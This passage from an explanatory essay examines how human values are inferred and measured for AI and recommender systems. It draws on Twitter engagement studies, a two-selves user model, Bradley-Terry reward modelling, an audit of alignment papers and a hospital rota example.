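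Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial. They think people who choose values for machines must still consider the arguments, because even an uncertain one can lower our confidence in a value. Some versions target particular values, such as retribution or favouring one's own species. The most ambitious version targets all values, so it can't help us correct them, because it leaves us no standard for choosing better ones.

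This debunking argument doesn't cast doubt on the need for insulin, which is a fact about bodies. The premise that we ought to prevent harm is more open to doubt, especially if we apply it mainly to people like ourselves. Debunking might improve that premise by leading us to apply it impartially, since Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations discredit self-interested values but not impartial concern for everyone.

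Defenders of informed preference would treat a value's evolutionary history as one more fact for people to learn. Some people might give up their taste for retribution after learning how it evolved, and others might keep it. Experiments could test how people respond. Followers of Dewey would care more about the effects of punishment than about the origin of the taste for retribution. But they would have to judge those effects by values such as sympathy and fairness, which evolution also influenced.

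Debunking can also affect whose preferences count. Dale and Saad suggest that an institution might disregard preferences that come from discredited beliefs about outsiders. The same reasoning could discredit a decision to exclude someone. For example, if people ignore digital minds' interests only because their ancestors never had to cooperate with any, that is a poor reason to exclude such minds.

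Dale and Saad would rather machines changed their values too little in response to these arguments than too much. They think a bad response could make almost any powerful machine dangerous, while a good one wouldn't make a dangerous machine safe. They propose a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks that acts only when its members largely agree, since a single argument is unlikely to mislead them all. They admit that this suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, so it wouldn't work for driving on a motorway.

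### Inferring value from behaviour on Twitter

Designers of recommendation systems have had to choose what to show users without agreement among philosophers, and most have relied on engagement, meaning clicks, replies, viewing time and similar behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treated this as a measurement problem. People may click out of curiosity or reply in anger, so they modelled whether a user valued a Twitter notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable that influences many kinds of behaviour.

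This hidden variable has to be connected to the ordinary meaning of "value", so the team used Twitter's "See less often" button as an anchor. They assumed that people never press it on a notification they value.

As an invented example, suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, and we assume users value half of them. Users click on 400. They also click on 30 per cent of notifications that Twitter sends at random, which the team assumed nobody values. So about 150 of the 500 unvalued notifications got a click, and the other 250 clicks were on valued ones.

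Suppose users pressed "See less often" on 30 of the 400 notifications they clicked. By assumption, all 30 were among the 150 unvalued ones, so users press the button on one in five of the unvalued notifications they click. Suppose also that 50 of the 400 got a reply, and that users pressed the button on one of those. At that rate, about five of the 50 were unvalued, so there is a 90 per cent chance that a user valued a notification that got a reply.

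The team fitted the real model to three days of Twitter data. It gave a 65 per cent chance of value after a click, 77 per cent after watching a video and 93 per cent after a reply. A version that ignored the link between clicking and pressing the button gave only 32 per cent after a click, below the 50 per cent assumed at the start. People often click on a notification to find out what it is before deciding to see less of that kind, so in that version a click lowered the estimated chance of value.

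The correction makes sense, but the team made it because the first results looked wrong. The final model's agreement with their expectations is therefore weak evidence that it measures value. Milli and colleagues list other evidence that designers should look for:

- whether the recorded behaviours cover enough of what "value" means
- whether people act for the reasons the model assumes
- whether the scores predict what users say in surveys
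- whether more users complain or leave once the platform uses the scores.

They carried out none of these checks. The checks matter because someone who can't resist an argument may reply angrily every day and never press "See less often", and this model counts all those replies as signs of value.

### What users say they want to see

In a later audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The comparison with followed accounts matters because people who follow angry accounts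 will see angry tweets under any system.

| What changed under engagement ranking | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

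In Twitter's own experiments, engagement ranking had kept people on the site longer. But users said they wanted its selections only slightly more than the latest tweets, and wanted its political selections less. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

The team then re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person, using that person's answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly fell. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell considerably, and people did not get more tweets from their own side. This may well be a better feed, but the team made the change because of a view about healthy public debate, not because users had asked for it.

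Nobody used the re-ranked feed, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the tweets available for re-ranking. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. So the audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences differ, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a platform followed stated preferences for a year.

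Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with users' values instead of their preferences about single posts. They asked 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about Schwartz's 19 values and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

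Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible for the mismatch. People tended to like and repost posts that expressed their own values, but the posts they replied to barely did. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so people who argue with posts they dislike may get more of them. The team had only 961 likes, reposts and replies to analyse and did not test this explanation experimentally. A mismatch also doesn't prove that users are badly served, since someone who values open debate may be glad to argue with opponents.

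### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform run only to please its users could still serve them badly. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, in which case the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user gets nothing more from the visit but stays until an item fails to hook them.

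Let v be the average value of an item while the user still wants more, and W the value of doing something else for the same time. Then on average

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the user wants, and the second covers the part they can't stop. If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both figures are zero. The table shows the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

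| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more gripping | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Too gripping | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If visits to a platform grow from five items to nine, their length doesn't show whether users are happier. As with rewards, the same behaviour fits more than one account of what people want. The last row describes someone who suddenly quits after a period of heavy use, which is hard to explain on the assumption that use means enjoyment.

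Gripping content may also be better content. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, the user gets the most value when p is about 0.55 and visits last about six items. Visits are longest, at 14 to 15 items, when p is about 0.9, but the user then gets no net value.

A platform could learn more by adding a short pause that gives the reflective self a chance to leave. If visits then became much shorter, impulse had probably been prolonging them. But the model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. A nurse might feel on reflection that they ought to spend every break reading medical journals, but be better off watching silly videos. Pauses could show how far the two selves disagree, but not which one the platform should serve.

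### Training language models on pairwise ratings

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train models on people's ratings. In the usual method, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers. The developers then adjust the language model so its answers score higher.

The scores usually come from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, then

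P(rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

This is the same curve as in the Rasch model, so a one-point lead again means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A single score for each answer requires that we can compare any two answers and that the distances between them add up, which Thurstone's additive test could check. The formula also treats disagreement between raters the same as indecision within one rater.

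Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, and the other 40 always prefer the gentle one. The blunt answer scores about 0.41 more. It would score the same if all 100 raters chose the blunt answer 60 per cent of the time. A language model trained only to raise the score would give everyone blunt answers, so in the first case 40 people would never get the answer they prefer. The result would be the same even if those 40 found blunt answers distressing and the other 60 hardly cared.

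Disagreement can also hide firm preferences completely. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, just as they would be if every rater were indifferent.

Li gives a medical example of differences that an average could hide. Nurses may learn to put more emphasis on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for them, while doctors may learn to put more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. An AI assistant trained on their pooled ratings might not suit either group.

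### An audit of 94 papers

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers understand human values in 94 papers on AI alignment. Of these papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, yet 90 per cent treated them as measurable and 82 per cent used preferences to represent them. Only 9 per cent based values on principles, and 91 per cent did not specify which group's values they referred to.

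These figures describe one tradition rather than the whole field. The team started from four influential papers closely associated with training models on human feedback, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They gave priority to the most cited papers and kept those that focused on value alignment. Papers found this way are especially likely to use preferences.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. Two members of the team read each paper, and they agreed about 89 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as measurable. But two people who each answered "measurable" for a random nine papers in ten would agree 82 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the readers scored 0.27 on this question and 0.37 on whether preferences stood for values.

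Smart and colleagues object that pairwise choices reduce complicated, culturally specific ideas to a binary. A developer could reply that ratings are a practical way to make a model more helpful, whatever they reveal about values. This defence is fair if the developer claims nothing more. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their method aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with human values in general.

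### What the five positions would change

Suppose the hospital buys software to plan the rota. The supplier trained it on nurses' past shifts and their choices between pairs of sample rotas, and advertises that it "knows what nurses value".

People who base values on needs would set limits that no rating could override, such as a minimum number of hours between shifts. They would judge the software by sleep, injuries and sick leave as well as by how much nurses liked it. This protects nurses who have grown used to bad rotas and no longer complain.

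An operationalist would first want the supplier to advertise what the software does, which is predict which of two rotas a nurse will pick. If the hospital later wanted to use the scores to set pay, an operationalist would ask for evidence that the scores also predict choices about pay.

Those who want values to pass axiom tests would check the choices before calculating any scores. They would ask each nurse about sets of three rotas several times. If the nurse's preferences are circular or the distances don't add up, they think the software should leave the rotas unranked and let the nurse choose.

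A psychometrician would add other indicators, such as shift swaps and confidential interviews, and check that their errors have different causes. They would also test whether a rating means the same thing for new nurses as for those with 20 years at the hospital. If new nurses are afraid to mark any rota as bad, their ratings will make poor rotas look acceptable.

Those who see values as reasons would have the software ask nurses why they avoid a shift and let them correct its explanation. A nurse who never works on one ward may dislike the work or may be avoiding a bully. Sending the nurse elsewhere would satisfy the preference in both cases, but if there is a bully, the hospital ought to deal with the bully.

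All five would still have to decide whose values the rota should serve. Dale and Saad suggest that the right target depends on whom a system can affect. An assistant that only reminds one nurse about vacancies can reasonably follow that nurse's wishes. A rota affects more people because it also determines who works at Christmas and how long patients wait for pain relief, but no patient rated any of the samples.
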